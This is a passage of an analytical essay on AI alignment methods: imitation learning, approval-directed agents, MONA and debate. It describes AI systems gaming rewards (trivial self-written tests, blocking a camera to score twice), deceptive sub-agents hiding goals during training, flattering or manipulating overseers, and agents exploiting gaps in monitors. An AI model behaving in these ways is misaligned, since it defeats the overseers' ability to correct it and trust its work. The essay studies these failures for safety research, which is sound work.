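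Cohen replied that D(human‖robot) is the right objective, since minimizing it amounts to predicting the human as well as possible. This is also the standard objective in practice. *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (2023) explains that behavioral cloning, the common method of imitation, trains a model to give high probability to the actions an expert took. With enough data, that is equivalent to minimizing the divergence of the expert from the imitator. Cohen expected such a learner to pick up everything a human does that it is able to learn. He said that asking for slow success as well is just wishing for a safe and more capable AI.

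On the block example, his objective gives no guidance, because every policy scores infinity. The scores become finite if the robot succeeds quickly by luck in 1% of trials. If it fails in the other 99%, D(human‖robot) is about 4.18 nats. If it instead stacks slowly in 94% and fails in 5%, the divergence is 4.33 nats. The policy that fails more often still scores better, because the human sometimes fails and never stacks slowly.

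Cohen's reply works better for a system that answers in text. Such a system can produce any sentence a person can, so no physical limit keeps the divergence infinite, and more training can reduce it. But limits on the system's ability have a similar effect. The official may spot the missing rainfall years at a glance, while a model could find them only by listing every year. If she never writes such lists but sometimes replies "I can't tell", training on her answers favors that reply over the list.

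Counting only whether the blocks end up stacked would solve the robot's problem. A robot that stacks slowly 95% of the time would then have zero divergence from the human in both directions. But someone has to decide that speed doesn't matter, and the behavior being copied doesn't show whether it does. *Against mimicry* falls back on maximizing something, such as a rater's score.

A robot can have a low D(human‖robot) and still contain Yudkowsky's hidden extras. Suppose a copy matches the official except that 1% of its answers contain something she would never write. D(official‖copy) is then only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, while D(copy‖official) is infinite. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines agents trained for reward and penalized for straying from such a copy. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful Bayesian imitator has to give some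 probability to actions the person would never take, because it can't yet rule them out. The agent can then raise the probability of those actions while incurring little penalty.

They prove that after an event that has never happened before, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while staying close to the imitator, no matter how safely the real person would act. This holds if the event and the reward both have short descriptions. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and their number falls extremely slowly. In an experiment with Mixtral, a language model then close to the state of the art, an agent exploited the imitator's failure to rule out simple behavior. The researchers called the result bad but not catastrophic.

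### Meeting halfway

*Mimicry and meeting halfway* proposes fixing the problem in the block example by letting the person change her behavior to suit the robot. In this scheme, Hugh is the human, Arthur is the AI system that learns from him, and Eva is another AI system that tries to tell their outputs apart.

In each round, Hugh and Arthur both attempt the task, and Eva guesses who produced which attempt. Training rewards Arthur when Eva mistakes its attempt for Hugh's. Hugh always has to complete the task, but otherwise he tries to pass for Arthur. With the blocks, Hugh soon finds that finishing in three seconds gives him away, so he slows down to ten. Arthur can also finish in ten seconds, and constant failure no longer helps it, because Hugh doesn't fail.

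Arthur can learn a task this way only if the task lies in what the essay calls the "intersection" of Hugh's and Arthur's abilities. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection includes no way to move. More precisely, the method fails when Eva can divide the successful ways of doing a task into two groups, such that Hugh can't learn any of Arthur's ways and Arthur can't learn any of Hugh's. The intersection may be much weaker than either Hugh's or Arthur's full abilities, so the essay's approach still relies on repeated amplification to reach higher ability.

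Hugh must also understand how Eva recognizes his actions, so Eva has to explain its guesses or let him learn by trial and error. This takes a lot of work, so Arthur would usually act alone after training. Occasionally the system would pause before carrying out Arthur's action. Hugh, who has not seen that action, would study the situation, consult Eva about what it would notice, and propose his own action. If Eva then correctly identified which action was Hugh's and which was Arthur's, it would gain a point and Arthur would lose one.

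This game does not reward results in the outside world, which is the main reason to think it is safe. It also gives Arthur a reason to avoid disasters, since Hugh would not cause one and Eva could use that difference to tell Arthur from Hugh. This holds only for harm that Eva can recognize. If she saw only a solved cube, a program that sent hidden phone signals would still pass.

### Asking when the models disagree

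*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) instead lets the imitator call the person when it is unsure. The imitator keeps several plausible models of her and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. It calls her with the probability left over. Suppose one model gives a 70% chance that the official will ask about rainfall next and a 30% chance that she will ask about the inspection, while another gives 50% to each. The imitator then asks about rainfall with probability 50%, asks about the inspection with probability 30%, and calls the official with probability 20%.

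An action gets no probability if even one of the models rules it out. The researchers can therefore prove that events that would be unlikely with the person in charge have a bounded probability under the imitator, and that calls to her become rare over time. They assume that the candidates include a correct model of her and that the imitator initially gives it enough weight.

The test case was a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three demanding clients. The imitator began with about half a million candidate models of her. Across twenty runs of 32,768 time steps each, it deferred to her about 487 times per run, and no client quit. She handled about 4% of the requests, since clients wanted a recommendation in three-eighths of the steps. Imitating a real person would require a far larger set of candidates. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* describes the full method as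 intractable, so any practical version would have to approximate it.

### How errors spread through a question tree

Amplification combines many copied answers, so small errors could add up. The ten-level question tree from the previous section contains 1,023 answers. If a copy gives a wrong answer 1% of the time and the errors are independent, the tree contains about ten errors on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.99¹⁰²³, or about 0.00003.

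Voting greatly reduces errors. If each copy has a 1% error rate and three copies answer each question by majority vote, a wrong answer requires at least two errors, which happens about three times in 10,000. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses a more efficient rule that keeps sampling answers until one leads by a set number of votes. With a lead of three votes and the same error rate, the rule needs slightly more than three samples per question on average. The paper reports that a practical lead makes a flawless run of a million steps likely even when single steps fail almost 10% of the time.

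| How the system answers each question | Chance that a given answer is wrong | Chance that all 1,023 are right |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1% | 0.00003 |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 0.03% | 0.74 |
| First answer to lead by three votes, independent errors | 0.0001% | 0.999 |
| Majority of three, a tenth of each copy's errors shared by all | 0.12% | 0.28 |
| Majority of three, all errors shared | 1% | 0.00003 |

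The last two rows are more realistic because copies of the official come from the same predictor and the same log of past answers. If the log contains nothing about snowmelt, all three copies may accept page 141 of the dam report, and the vote would then be unanimous and wrong. Even if only a tenth of the errors are shared, the chance of a flawless tree falls from 0.74 to 0.28.

The official doesn't need a flawless tree, though. If a copy wrongly tells her that the inspection missed part of the wall, the rainfall gap still settles the question. She may also notice that a reply contradicts something she has read.

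The final answer's chance of being wrong depends on q, the chance that a wrong reply makes the answer above it wrong. Each answer above the last level uses two replies, so its chance of being wrong is at most 1% plus 2q times the chance that a single reply is wrong. If q is one quarter, the final answer is wrong at most 2% of the time, however deep the tree. If q is one half, the bound rises by one percentage point with each level, reaching 10% after ten levels. If q is above one half, the bound grows rapidly with depth and soon exceeds 100%.

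Errors can also build up within one conversation. A wrong step by the copy may lead to a situation the person would never have reached, so the copy has no examples of what she would do there. Cohen and colleagues cite a known bound for imitation over T steps. If the copy errs at a rate ε in situations the person would reach, its error when it acts alone is at most T²ε. For ten steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 100%, so it provides no guarantee. If recovery from mistakes is possible, better training can lower the bound to Tε, or 10% in this example.

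All of this arithmetic concerns honest mistakes. A flaw that people can't detect, such as Yudkowsky's hidden Y, may pass every reader on the way up, so q could be close to one. Voting doesn't help if every copy contains the same flaw.

### Whether a strong imitator is safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of humans would very probably not cause human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept extinction if they did. A system that took control and then let humanity die out would be easy to tell from a person, but training pushes an imitator to be indistinguishable from people.

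The historical half of this argument is weak. Nobody has controlled all of humanity because nobody has been able to, which is little evidence of what people would do if they could. An imitator might be safe only because it lacked the power. The claim about extinction is stronger, since it depends on what people want.

Most of the paper rebuts six arguments that some part of an imitator could turn the whole system to its own ends. David Krueger argues that "achieve this goal optimally" is a simpler rule than "achieve it as a human would", so a learner may adopt the simpler rule. Cohen and Hutter reply that a person's attempt at a goal looks nothing like a plan that starts by seizing the world's resources, and that the rule has to fit all the learner's data, most of which is plainly human. Yudkowsky argues that anything able to simulate human planning contains a planner that could act for itself.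 Cohen and Hutter reply that a planner's output is only a description of actions. Predicting what the official would write does not require a planner that controls the computer it runs on.

Cohen and Hutter's answer on deception is more tentative. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a network in which one part produces good behavior during training to protect its own goals, then acts on those goals later. Cohen and Hutter respond that in an imitator, that part's only useful job during training would be to approve an honest prediction every time. A constant "yes" would do the same job, so training should gradually remove the deceptive part. They admit that this "is not a knockdown argument", because it depends on how the network is built.

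Another argument concerns limits on computation. Suppose the imitator behaves like a Bayesian learner that prefers short programs and can run only those that need fairly little computation. The honest hypothesis, a direct model of the official's brain, needs a long description and so starts with very low probability. Facts about evolution, schooling and her profession could shorten the description, but a full simulation of the world that produced her would take too much computation. A program that reasons cleverly about the world could use the same facts with little computation and so predict her better than the honest hypothesis does. According to the argument, such reasoning can't be completely separated from pursuing goals, so the winning program might be an agent that predicts her well until an error serves its goals.

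This would get around one of Cohen and Hutter's best replies. Christiano suggested in 2016 that a predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings are producing its data to manipulate it. Cohen and Hutter respond that the data always has a simpler explanation, which leaves out the beings and keeps the process they would have used to choose the data. But a predictor with limited computation may be unable to run the simpler explanation.

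One objection is that short programs that reason well tend to run slowly, and a network has only a fixed amount of computation for each answer. Defenders of the argument reply that training favors the simpler programs among those that fit within that limit, so speed matters only for determining which programs fit. Christiano pointed to existing language models, which seemed to plan mostly because they imitate people who plan. He counted each stronger model of this kind as weak evidence that the danger is further off. The argument's proponent agreed that language models had probably not reached the dangerous point and could not name a milestone that would mark it.

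Cohen and Hutter argue more convincingly than their opponents that imitation is not inherently dangerous. But they assume that an advanced imitator stays humanlike in new situations, and the argument from limited computation is a reason to doubt that. Their reasoning also covers less of amplification than it first appears to, because after a few rounds the assistant imitates a team that can do things no person has ever done, so the record of human behavior rules out less.

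Their conclusion applies only to imitators, and they consider agents trained to maximize long-term reward a serious danger. Further training can turn an imitator into such an agent. For example, if a Pac-Man program learned from players who avoided eating the ghosts and then continued training on the game's score, it would soon start eating them.

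## Choosing approved actions without simulating the human

A system can aim for a person's approval instead of copying her. *Against mimicry* suggests this for the robot that can only stack blocks slowly. Christiano calls such a system an approval-directed agent and the person its overseer.

### Predicting a rating for every action

The simplest version, described in Christiano's Arbital essay, assumes a system that can estimate the probability of any sentence. For each possible action, the agent uses this system to estimate the rating, from 0 to 1, that the overseer would give if she understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

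In the dam case, the agent might predict that the official would give 0.1 to "the report is sound", 0.8 to "the conclusion doesn't follow" and 0.9 to the same verdict with the two missing years attached. It would send her the third answer because that has the highest predicted rating. She spends no time rating answers, so one overseer can supervise many agents. But the agent still contains an explicit human model, which predicts her rating of an answer, whereas H′ in the 2018 experiment predicted the answer itself.

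This difference helps because people can often recognize a good action that they would not have thought of. But an action has to look good to both the agent and the overseer, so the weaker of the two limits how good the agent's decisions can be. A chess program would pass up a winning move if the overseer would not see the point of it even after hours of thought. Christiano suggests having the overseer rate smaller decisions, such as which line of play to examine next. If the program could predict how she would rate each of billions of such decisions after thinking hard about it, it might play far better than she does.

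The loop makes one prediction per candidate action. If the action is a twenty-word sentence from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ candidates, so the agent needs some other way to find a short list.

### Why low-level steps must follow heuristics

The rating predictor also makes decisions, such as which calculation to do first. If it chose calculations only because they improved its predictions, the agent would contain a part that pursues a goal. Christiano would prefer these internal decisions to be based on approval too, so that the agent does a calculation because the overseer would rate that step highly.

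A program can't choose every step by predicting whether the overseer would approve. It moves data from one register, a small store inside the processor, to another because that is the next instruction, and predicting approval would itself require moving data between registers. Suppose that predicting one rating takes a million such moves. If the program chose each move by comparing the predicted ratings of two options, a single prediction would take two trillion moves. Each of those would need its own comparison, so the program would never act.

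The lowest steps therefore have to follow fixed instructions or simple heuristics, which form an implicit decision procedure. A programmer selects a heuristic because she expects people to approve of the results, or a training process keeps it because people approved of its past results. When the agent runs, it applies the heuristic without listing the alternatives, estimating a rating for each or working out what the overseer would think after a few hours. An agent for the dam might compare the years each estimate is based on with the years in the data, because officials gave high ratings to earlier answers that did this.

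The regress argument shows that every approval-directed agent has some implicit steps, but not how many. The only implicit steps could be the machine instructions that run a detailed model of the overseer, or the whole policy could be one learned heuristic. Christiano adds that goal-directed agents face the same regress, and that the two kinds of agent would use the same heuristics in perhaps most cases. For example, someone reading the rule about years couldn't tell whether it was selected for approval or for accuracy.

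The decision procedure a policy learns depends on how training assigns credit. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) trained policies from rewards alone and compared the results with four candidate procedures. The policy came closest to looking one step ahead when each action earned credit only for immediate progress, and to planning over all the remaining steps when actions also earned full credit for later progress. Two teams could therefore train an agent on the same task and get different procedures just because one rated single steps and the other rated finished work.

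### Three ways to build the same decision

Christiano once wrote a function to decide which of two methods an optimization program should use for its next step. The function used a simple heuristic and performed only moderately well. He could instead have labeled some examples "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a classifier to predict his label. The classifier could also have requested more training data from him when its confidence was low.

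His general definition suggests another version, which predicts his rating of each method and picks the higher-rated one. In a reinforcement learning version, the policy tries a method, a rater scores the choice, and training makes highly rated choices more likely.

| Implementation | What people supply | Model calls, two methods | Model calls, 100 candidates | What the model computes when it runs |
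|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict each rating | Example ratings | 2 | 100 | The expected rating of every option |
| Classifier that can ask for help | Labeled choices, and more when it asks | 1 | 1 | The label the person would give, or a request for help |
| Policy trained on ratings | Ratings during training | 1 | 1 | A choice |

The single call for 100 candidates assumes a fixed list, with one model output for each candidate. If the candidates change every time, the model has to read them all or produce an action directly.

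The classifier avoids the loop, but it is still a narrow human model because it predicts a label. Only the policy trained on ratings is designed without predicting a person, although its network might learn to predict the rater anyway. Training such a policy often involves a predictor too. OpenAI's *gathering human feedback* describes software in which one component learns which actions a human would approve of, and an agent learns from that component's scores. Once trained, the policy can run without the predictor.

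Training a policy saves computation only if the policy is then used for enough decisions. If training takes five million practice decisions, each with one call to the policy and one to a rating predictor, it uses ten million calls, not counting the computation needed to update the policy. With 100 candidates, the loop needs 99 more calls per decision than the policy, so training starts to save computation overall after about 101,000 decisions.

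This count leaves out one advantage of the classifier, which is that asking for help is one of its outputs from the start. A policy trained on ratings will ask only if raters reward it for asking. Christiano recommends that when the stakes are high, the overseer should sometimes make the agent consult her even if it has correctly predicted what she wants. The agent then gets used to asking, and will also ask when its prediction is confident but wrong.

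### Judging an action and judging an outcome

All of these versions require someone to define the rating the overseer would give on reflection. *Abstract approval-direction* argues that this is much easier for actions than for outcomes. Suppose an agent has to choose between boxes A and B, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer only has to judge which box is more likely to contain the diamond, given what the agent knows and how long it has to think. She doesn't have to find out where the diamond is, even though enough investigation would reveal it.

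Suppose the agent's evidence gives a 0.7 probability that the diamond is in box A and 0.3 that it is in box B. The overseer will see the same evidence, and perhaps some more, and will rate each box by her own final probability. If the extra evidence is equally likely to leave her at 0.9 or 0.5 for box A, her expected rating of A is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7, the same as the agent's estimate. Her expected rating of B is 0.3, so an agent that wants a high rating chooses the same box as one that wants the diamond.

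This fails if she knows less than the agent. The agent may have seen someone put the diamond in B, while she hasn't and would still rate A at 0.7. The agent then gets more reward for choosing A, the empty box. She therefore needs to know everything the agent knows, but nothing more.

An agent that pursues good outcomes needs a far more demanding definition. To rate a whole future on reflection, the overseer might have to judge billions of years in worlds as strange to her as ours would be to the first farmers. Christiano thinks she would have to learn more than humanity yet knows and become far wiser. Nobody can reflect this much, so a system could only guess at the result. But people can spend a few hours judging one action, and a designer can train a system on their ratings. Short reflection is also less likely to change what the overseer cares about. After centuries of hypothetical thought,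 she might lose interest in the real world or conclude that she lives in a simulation.

The remaining difficulty is giving her the agent's knowledge. *Learn policies or goals?* has her work with another approval-directed agent, so that only the two together need to be smart enough to evaluate the action. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) takes a more direct approach, training a single language model to act both as an assistant and as an observer that answers questions about the assistant's behavior and hidden traits. Because the two share one network, training the observer could change the assistant, and the observer might then describe the assistant as it was before the change. The method therefore also trains the assistant to keep behaving much as it did before. Such an observer could tell the official how the assistant tends to act, but in the diamond example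 it would also have to report particular facts.

### Rating a risky action

Even an overseer who knows more than the agent can give ratings that lead it to take bad risks. In Christiano's example, an agent must decide whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. It believes the overseer knows whether the bridge will hold. If she gives 1 to the better action and 0 to the other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01. The agent drives across, although a small delay would be far better than a 1% chance of disaster.

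One remedy is to make the ratings reflect how bad each mistake is. Suppose she still gives 0 for driving onto a bridge that collapses and 1 for the best action, but now gives 0.995 for waiting when the bridge would have held.

| Action | Rating if the bridge holds (99%) | Rating if it collapses (1%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross, all-or-nothing ratings | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Wait, all-or-nothing ratings | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
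| Cross, ratings that price the risk | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Wait, ratings that price the risk | 0.995 | 1 | about 0.995 |

Waiting now has the higher expected rating. If an unnecessary delay lowers the rating by d and a collapse lowers it by 1, waiting is better whenever 0.99d < 0.01, which means the delay is less than 1/99 as bad as the collapse. Waiting's expected rating is higher by at most 0.01, so a rating predictor with larger errors than that could still send the car across.

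Christiano's other remedy makes the gap much wider. The overseer gives a high rating only to the action that was best given what the agent knew, so crossing the bridge gets a 0 unless the agent knew it was safe. He recommends using both remedies, which is easier if the overseer understands what the agent is thinking.

### Replacing the imitator with an optimizer

An overseer who needs help from other agents is again relying on an amplified team. In HCHᴾ, her assistants predict what she would say. Max-HCH replaces the predictor with an optimizer A. paulfchristiano defines max-HCHᴬ as the output A produces when it maximizes the score given by humans who consult max-HCHᴬ.

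In the dam example, A proposes an answer and the official scores it. Before scoring it, she may ask which years the flood estimate covers. Another run of A answers her by searching for the reply that an official with similar help would score highest.

Doing this as a literal search would require far too many scores. Suppose that A considers 100 candidates per question and that the official asks two subquestions about each. A single level, where she scores answers without help, takes 100 scores. Two levels take 100 + 200 × 100 = 20,100 scores, and three take more than four million, whereas an imitation tree with three levels needs seven answers. Reinforcement learning avoids this growth because, once a trained policy answers the subquestions, scoring an answer takes one human judgment and two calls to the policy.

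The optimizer can answer differently from the official, which is probably why paulfchristiano expects max-HCHᴬ to match the ability of its learning algorithm but has more doubts about HCHᴾ. The same freedom makes max-HCH riskier. Its replies are whatever scored highest, even if they only look right, while replies in an HCHᴾ tree are predictions of what a person would say. A misleading reply at one level of max-HCH can also make a wrong answer at the next level look right.

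In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano proposes a system of this general kind that uses human scores sparingly. For every decision, a learner A proposes an action, and in 99% of cases the system takes it. In the remaining 1%, a second learner, B, may challenge the proposal. If B doesn't, the system takes the action and B scores 0. If B challenges it, a human operator studies the proposal with as many AI assistants as she needs. She gives A +1 or −1 for the quality of the action, and B +1 or −1 for whether the challenge was appropriate. The system then asks A for a new action.

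B therefore gains by challenging whenever it thinks the operator is more likely than not to agree. Out of a million actions, 10,000 reach B, and if B challenges one in twenty, the operator has 500 to review. A makes its proposal before the system decides whether to allow a challenge, so A can't behave well only when B is able to challenge it. But a single disastrous action has only a 1% chance of reaching B. The operator's assistants are more cautious, since every action they propose goes to a challenger.

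Christiano says this design rests on the hopes that agents will be nearly as good at explaining their actions as at choosing them, that the operator will be able to judge explanations with her assistants' help, and that no agent will learn to corrupt the evaluation. He had earlier added a slightly less intelligent filter to check messages before the operator saw them. He dropped it after concluding that its limitations gave no assurance, because the smarter agents might implicitly communicate with it.

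### Exploiting mistakes in the ratings

The more actions an agent compares, the more likely it is to find one that the overseer rates highly by mistake. Suppose an agent has one good action and 99 harmful ones, and the overseer has a 1% chance of rating each harmful action above the good one. If her mistakes are independent, the chance that she rates at least one harmful action above the good one is 1 − 0.99⁹⁹, or about 63%. With 999 harmful actions, this is almost certain. An imitator has the same opportunity to make mistakes, but it does not search for actions that the overseer overrates.

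Learned ratings also have this problem. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) recounts that Gao and colleagues found that optimizing a policy against a learned reward model first raises its score on a more trusted measure, then lowers it. Very capable agents might even find actions that distort the overseer's judgment as soon as she looks at them. *Abstract approval-direction* notes that some AI safety researchers consider this fatal to the approach.

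Christiano's main check is that the overseer can consult other AI systems about as powerful as the agent, which might expose a deceptive answer. Those systems can't help if the answer makes her register approval before she consults them, so he also suggests having her approve of the agent's internal steps. Suppose a certain phrase would stop the official from asking about rainfall. An agent that maximizes her rating of its answer has a reason to find that phrase. The phrase would work on her, but she would give a low rating to the step "look for wording that discourages questions", so an agent with approved steps would never look for it.

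*Abstract approval-direction* uses V(a) for the overseer's rating of a final action a and describes two ways to organize such an agent. Designers could select every internal decision for its effect on V(a), or give each internal decision i its own rating function Vᵢ. Christiano prefers separate functions where possible. But ordinary training adjusts a network by working backward from its output, which captures only crude information about which internal steps are good. If that information is too crude, the agent will effectively go back to selecting its steps for their effect on V(a). *Concrete approval-directed agents* leaves open whether human feedback can shape internal processes directly.

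This is a serious gap, because the policy that needs only one call per decision is usually the one whose internal steps nobody has rated. It needs only one call because many judgments have been compressed into a network, but the proposed protection requires someone to judge what happens inside that network.

Another remedy is to keep the agent close to a policy that people already trust. One version, called quantilization, picks at random from the best-rated tenth of what the trusted policy would do. This makes no action more than ten times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. If the trusted policy would do something disastrous once in a million decisions, the new agent would do it at most once in 100,000. Penalizing the average divergence from the trusted policy gives a weaker guarantee, because Cohen, Bengio and colleagues showed that an agent may exploit an imitator's uncertainty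 while incurring little penalty.

In a later discussion, Christiano called such constraints tricky but perhaps helpful. He was more concerned that designers have to fix the overseer's weaknesses anyway, because a competitive system needs to search many actions for the best one when it runs. Another participant replied that a search by the overseer would probably be safer than one by the training process, because the overseer knows the particular situation and can decide how many candidates to test and how to avoid generating one that exploits a flaw in the ratings.

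Christiano's level of concern also varies between essays. In *imitation and justification*, he suspects that actions that exploit the ratings won't be a serious problem for practical approval-directed systems. *Mimicry and meeting halfway* implies that approval becomes less safe as systems become more powerful and useful, since it considers approval more suitable for weak reasoners, which are unlikely to fool the user, and imitation more suitable for very powerful ones, which can copy people successfully.

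### Approving one step at a time

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind test a method in which an overseer approves an agent's visible steps instead of its thoughts. They train the agent to maximize rᴵ + rᴬ at each step, where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. She makes this estimate without seeing what the step led to. Rewards from later steps are not counted, so the agent gains nothing by preparing a trick that earns reward later unless the overseer already approves of the preparation.

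In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its code scored well on those tests but badly on better ones that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA received a lower measured reward but wrote much better code.

Another test is a small grid world called Camera Dropbox, where an agent should score once but can score twice if it blocks a camera. Heath reports from the published results that agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning cheated 91.5% of the time. With exact approval, agents never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

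Heath then replaced the exact approval with a learned version. One classifier estimated the probability that a step belonged to intended behavior, another estimated the probability that it belonged to cheating, and the difference was the reward. In the best run, the agent again never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. The short training may explain the low score as well as the learned approval does. The absence of cheating is also weak evidence, because an agent that has barely learned the task has had little chance to learn to cheat.

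MONA doesn't prevent mistakes about a single step. If a user prefers flattery to the truth, an agent can still earn approval by flattering her. Farquhar and colleagues also accept the limit that Christiano described for chess, that an overseer who rates only what she understands won't reward a good move she doesn't understand. She would not have rewarded the move AlphaGo played in 2016 that baffled leading Go players and turned out to be brilliant. They present MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for today's, where the risks are still limited.

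### What "on reflection" requires

Wei Dai, another AI safety researcher, objected that an approval-directed agent has to learn what it means for someone to consider an action at length, and that it needs a model of the current person as a starting point. He therefore doubted that the approach is much more robust than learning that person's values, though he leaned toward Christiano's program overall.

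A commenter replied that errors in predicted approval would make the agent perform worse but would not turn it against its users. The agent does what the predictor recommends at each step and has not been selected to maximize a signal. Christiano argues similarly that if an apathetic overseer rates actions superficially, the agent will behave halfheartedly and the overseer will soon notice. An agent with a flawed goal, by contrast, would have a reason to hide the flaw.

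These replies work best for the classifier and for a loop over a few ordinary actions. They are less convincing for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, because training does select that policy for its score. Dai's objection also becomes harder to answer as the required reflection gets longer. People can supply ratings after a few hours of thought, and a model can learn from them, but if considered judgment takes years, the agent has to extrapolate without examples.

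Steven Byrnes asked in 2026 whether approval-directed agents could work without iterated amplification, whose algorithms he thinks won't scale to very capable systems. He sees two obstacles. First, an agent might evaluate billions or trillions of plans, so it needs a learned substitute for the overseer, and the substitute may diverge from her. Second, the substitute is limited to what she knows. If the agent is inventing a new technology and considers an idea from physics that she has never heard of, her imagined approval gives it no guidance.

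Byrnes finds an example of choosing actions by someone's approval in human pride. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could impress Hugh by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But Alex rejects the plan as soon as he thinks of it, because the Hugh he imagines disapproves of it now. This shows that an intelligent mind can judge its plans by someone's present approval and so avoid manipulating him. However, the imagined Hugh is a model of a person, so the example supports explicitly predicting approval more than it supports following rules that involve no such prediction. A commenter asked what would correct the imagined approval if it had drifted away from what is actually good. Byrnes writes that he doesn't know whether the analogy leads to a safe design.

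## How many human judgments debate needs

An agent that checks every plan against a person's imagined approval needs that approval at every step. Debate can work with far fewer human judgments, because the judge rules only on the last point in dispute. Researchers have worked out how few judgments debate can use and what the debaters must be able to do for it to work.

### Why a limited judge can settle very long computations

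To prove theorems about debate, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They assumed that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

Alone, such a judge can settle only problems she can solve herself. If one helper proposes a solution, she can also settle problems whose solutions are easy to check, a class called NP. If an opponent may reply, she can settle questions of the form "Is there a statement x that no reply y refutes?" Each further statement adds a layer to the questions she can settle. When the number of statements can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time.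 The proof uses the standard fact that every problem in PSPACE is equivalent to a game whose ending is easy to check and in which the first player can force a win exactly when the answer is "yes".

For example, suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She also has to give a count for each half of the range. The true counts are 15 and 10, so she must misstate at least one, say by claiming 11 for the upper half. Bob disputes that count, and Alice has to split the upper half in the same way. After at most seven splits they are arguing about a single number, perhaps 91, which Alice calls prime. The judge only has to check a few sums and divide 91 by 7 to decide that Bob wins. For primes up to 2⁶⁴, a range of about 18 quintillion numbers, the debate needs only 64 splits.

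Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and don't expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem shows that a weak judge need not limit what debate can settle if the debaters are strong enough.

### What the image experiment showed

"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment with handwritten digits that tested whether honesty still has an advantage when the judge makes mistakes. The judge was a classifier trained beforehand to recognize digits from a few random pixels, and it stayed fixed during the debates. The debaters had no training. A search program chose each pixel by simulating 10,000 continuations and scoring them with the judge itself, so the debaters had a perfect model of their judge.

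| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar may change its claim | Honest wins, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The third column is the fairest comparison with random pixels, because in both cases the judge chooses among all ten digits. In that column, honest debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 11 to 15 percentage points. Much of the remaining gain came from making the liar commit to a false digit, even though the liar won on an image if any of the nine possible lies worked.

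The successful lies mostly involved 8s and 9s, such as passing off a 4 as a 9. Debaters could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit, so the honest debater could not show an empty spot where a 9 would have a stroke. This rule limited the debate as much as the judge's skill did.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people debate whether a hidden photo shows a cat or a dog, and each debater may reveal one pixel. In informal games, they found it extremely hard to lie successfully, but they reported no formal results.

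### Noisy answers and limited debaters

People's answers vary, so the method of splitting a computation in half fails. Suppose a model of the dam draws each year's rainfall at random. To defend the report, Alice could present thirty dry years in a row. Such a run almost never happens, but each year is plausible by itself, so Bob can't point to a wrong step. Irving and colleagues left this problem open. They also let the honest debater use unlimited computation, so winning might require a search that no real system could finish.

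*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) addresses both problems. It describes a task as a plan with T steps. Some steps are ordinary computation, and others send a question to a black box, which returns a human's answer but not the process behind it. "Doubly-efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge have limited computing time, though the dishonest debater may have unlimited time.

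When the human always gives the same answer to the same question, the protocol is short:

1. Alice carries out the plan and writes down every step, including the human answers that she predicts.
2. Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong, and the earlier entries that it depends on.
3. The judge checks that step alone. If it contains a question for a human, a real person answers it.

In the dam case, the plan might have 10,000 steps, one of which asks whether the correction on page 141 makes up for the missing rainfall records. Alice writes "yes". Bob names that step, a person reads the page and answers "no", and Alice loses. If Alice's final result is wrong, at least one of her steps must be wrong, so Bob can find an error by checking them all. An honest debater needs only a little more time than carrying out the plan would take. The number of questions for real people stays the same however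 long the plan is.

When answers are noisy, Alice states a probability. Suppose a researcher is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn and plans to exclude those with clear flaws. Alice predicts that three-quarters of people would call a certain study flawed. To turn 0.75 into a single answer that neither debater controls, each debater picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part. If they pick 0.7 and 0.6, the result is 0.3, which is below 0.75, so Alice records "flawed". The result is random as long as one debater is honest, so Alice can no longer choose an outcome such as thirty dry years. If Bob disputes the 0.75 itself, the judge asks many people about the study and compares the share who call it flawed with 0.75.

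This protocol also requires that if the probability of each human answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final result shifts by less than Kδ, for some number K. For the average of many yes-or-no answers, K is about 1. But if the plan's result depends on whether the number of "yes" answers is odd, changing any one answer flips the result, and K can be as large as the number of answers. The number of human answers the judge needs grows with K², so the protocol saves work only if K is well below the square root of T.

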